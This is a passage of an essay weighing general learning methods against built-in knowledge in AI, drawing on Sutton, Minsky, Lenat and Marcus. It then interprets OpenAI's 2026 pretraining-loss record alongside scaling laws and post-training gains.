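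Brooks was right that human design hasn't gone away, but designers now build in less knowledge of particular subjects, as Sutton would expect. The transformer is a human invention, though it contains almost nothing about any particular subject. In 2020 Google researchers showed that a transformer with hardly any built-in assumptions about images could match the best convolutional networks if it trained on enough pictures. With less data, the convolutional networks still did better. Built-in structure therefore reduces the amount of data a network needs, and it matters less as data and computation grow.

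OpenAI's chief scientist now describes the field in similar terms. According to Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, modern AI's techniques for different abilities mostly make use of intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, even though the field looks from a distance like a collection of techniques. That process is training a network to predict a very large amount of data. This is equivalent to training it to compress the data, because good predictions allow short codes. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 needs one bit, while one with a probability of 1/1,024 needs ten.

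In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton was doubtful about language models. He agreed that they use huge amounts of computation, but they also absorb huge amounts of human knowledge, so he thought they might turn out to be another case of the mistake he had described. In his view, a language model learns what a person would write next rather than what will happen in the world if it does something, and it has no goal against which to judge the result. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, and he didn't think imitating people was a good starting point for such systems.

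Events have supported half of this. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers now use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The gains have been large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

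So learning from results added something that imitation hadn't, as Sutton would expect. But developers applied it to models that had first learned from human writing, so imitation seems to be a very useful start. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model access it, which may lend some support to Lenat's and Hanson's views.

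The Bitter Lesson is difficult to refute because it gives no date by which general methods should win. If a system with a lot of built-in knowledge is ahead today, a supporter can say that the general method hasn't had enough computation yet. Sutton's doubts about language models have the same weakness. They could be entirely right about the 2030s and still be of little use in judging which systems worked best in 2026.

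### Minsky, Lenat and Marcus on combining methods

Researchers may not need to choose between general methods and built-in knowledge. Minsky argued in 1990 that it was wrong to ask whether symbolic programs or neural networks were better. Symbolic programs could plan, search and keep track of goals within goals, but couldn't deal with exceptions and near misses. Neural networks were good at noticing resemblances but bad at reasoning in steps.

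He gave an example of how badly logic handles resemblance. The statement "A or B or C or D" means that at least one of the four letters is true, and "A and B, or A and C, or A and D, or B and C, or B and D, or C and D" means that at least two are. The statements look very different, but a program that counts true letters can immediately detect that they are closely related. What counts as similar also depends on the purpose. Two identical-looking armchairs are equally good for sitting in, but if one is much heavier, they are quite different for somebody who has to carry them upstairs.

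Minsky therefore wanted a system to hold several descriptions of the same thing. Hearing "Mary gave Jack the book" might produce a picture of the scene, a standard sequence of events for giving, and some guesses about Mary's motives. If one kind of reasoning got stuck, a manager would switch to another. The managers are the least developed part of the theory. Minsky named several mechanisms for coordinating the descriptions, but he called them conjectures, and they are too vague to test against today's models.

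Minsky argued that a uniform neural network doing two unrelated tasks at once has to divide into two separate parts, or the tasks will interfere with each other. If one of those tasks has two parts of its own, each gets at most a quarter of the network, and further divisions eventually leave nothing with enough resources. He also argued that a uniform network can't pause one problem to solve a smaller one inside it, because the second would overwrite the first. He thought that enough short-term memory would easily fix this limitation.

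The point about memory was good. Language models write down intermediate results and read them back, and GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the setup preserved its earlier reasoning. But Minsky was wrong that giving a trained network a different job would generally mean changing all its connections. A language model can translate a letter, write a program or prove a theorem with the same weights, depending only on the text it receives.

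In 2023, Lenat and Marcus updated the case for combining methods. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, such as explaining its reasoning, weighing arguments for and against, and knowing the context in which something is true. They thought language models were fluent but unreliable, while Cyc was reliable but far from fluent. Cyc could reject a model's false statements, derive consequences that the model had missed, and generate true sentences for the model to train on. The model could suggest new statements for Cyc and translate between English and CycL.

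Translation is the riskiest part. If an argument needs five statements and the model translates each correctly 95% of the time, all five are right only about 77% of the time. When one is wrong, Cyc would reason correctly from the mistranslated statement, and its explanation would look as convincing as a sound one. The proposal also does not solve Cyc's old problem of finding the few relevant statements among millions. A language model might help with that, as simple learned guidance did in 2016.

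There is still no public evidence that adding Cyc to a language model works better than the model alone. Other hybrids have done very well. AlphaProof combined a trained network with the proof checker Lean, and language models now routinely write programs and run them. The symbolic part of these systems is a small, general tool, such as a checker or a programming language. It contains the rules of logic or arithmetic but hardly any common sense, which the model has learned from text. These systems are much closer to Minsky's general idea than to Lenat's plan for a giant store of hand-written facts.

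Even this success needs qualification, because general language models later reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad without a proof checker. "Hybrid" is also loosely defined. Marcus counted Astra's notation as a vindication, although no engineer had added a symbolic component for it. If a network that writes symbols counts as a hybrid, then every language model is one, and the hybrid view no longer predicts anything.

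### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models from GPT-3.5 onward predict text after pretraining. It's the most direct evidence so far on how quickly the general method Pachocki described is improving.

The measure is the model's average surprise at the next token, which researchers call pretraining loss or log-perplexity. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees "I really like", and we look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". We do this for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

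L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or about 0.77. A perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 2.15.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It covers 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same private collection of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

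Ordinary scaling laws would predict a slowdown. A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as the computation used in training, C, grows:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If α is 0.05 and the removable part starts at 1, the gains look like this:

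| Computation | Removable loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.086 |

Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss a little less than the one before. If computation had been growing threefold a year, it would have to grow at least 3^7, or 2,187-fold, a year to make the loss fall seven times as fast on its own. No company can keep that up. Taken at face value, the record therefore suggests that OpenAI found much better ways to train its models.

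However, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research all at once, and then caught up on the larger training runs it had missed. The steep part of the graph would then be due partly to delayed computation and partly to delayed ordinary progress.

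The record fits this well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The later fall in loss looks so steep partly because the loss had barely fallen before. Over the whole period, it fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, only about twice the rate before the fall steepened.

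The measurements may also be imperfect. OpenAI used a fairly small amount of text, and its models have divided text into tokens differently, which can change the score unless somebody corrects for it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz and I doubt it, because the models' other abilities also improved greatly in 2026. But broad indices of capability don't show a matching break. In early December, METR researchers hypothesised that this might be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

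The record doesn't show whether the improvement came from better design or more computation. To find out, we would need to know how much computation went into each model, and Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against computation. If two models used the same amount and the newer one had a much lower loss, something other than computation must have improved.

Faster progress than scaling laws predict is some evidence against relying on computation alone, but hardly any evidence for hand-designed modules. The lower loss could come from cleaner text, which would fit Lenat and Hanson's emphasis on knowledge, or from a better procedure for adjusting the weights, which would make Sutton's general method more efficient. Neither is design in Yudkowsky's sense of working out which parts a mind needs and building them.

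Pretraining also explains only part of recent progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models with public weights. Among models that predicted text equally well, newer ones were still more capable, and their scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 35% to 75%, and may not apply to OpenAI's models. But it suggests that a large share of recent progress came from what developers do after pretraining.

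Yudkowsky responded to the graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to understand why prediction produces intelligence. It also applies to his own 2002 theory, which listed the parts of a mind but gave no way to predict when a network would learn them.

Pachocki thinks AI could bring a burst of new training methods as early as 2027, much as it has brought new proofs in mathematics. That would be the next test of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. If the new methods turn out to be hundreds of small improvements that several companies find at about the same time, Hanson's picture of innovation will look right, though his dates were wrong. If a few ideas let one company's system pull far ahead within weeks, that would be the foom Yudkowsky expected, though it would have started from the kind of simple,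 general network he had underestimated.
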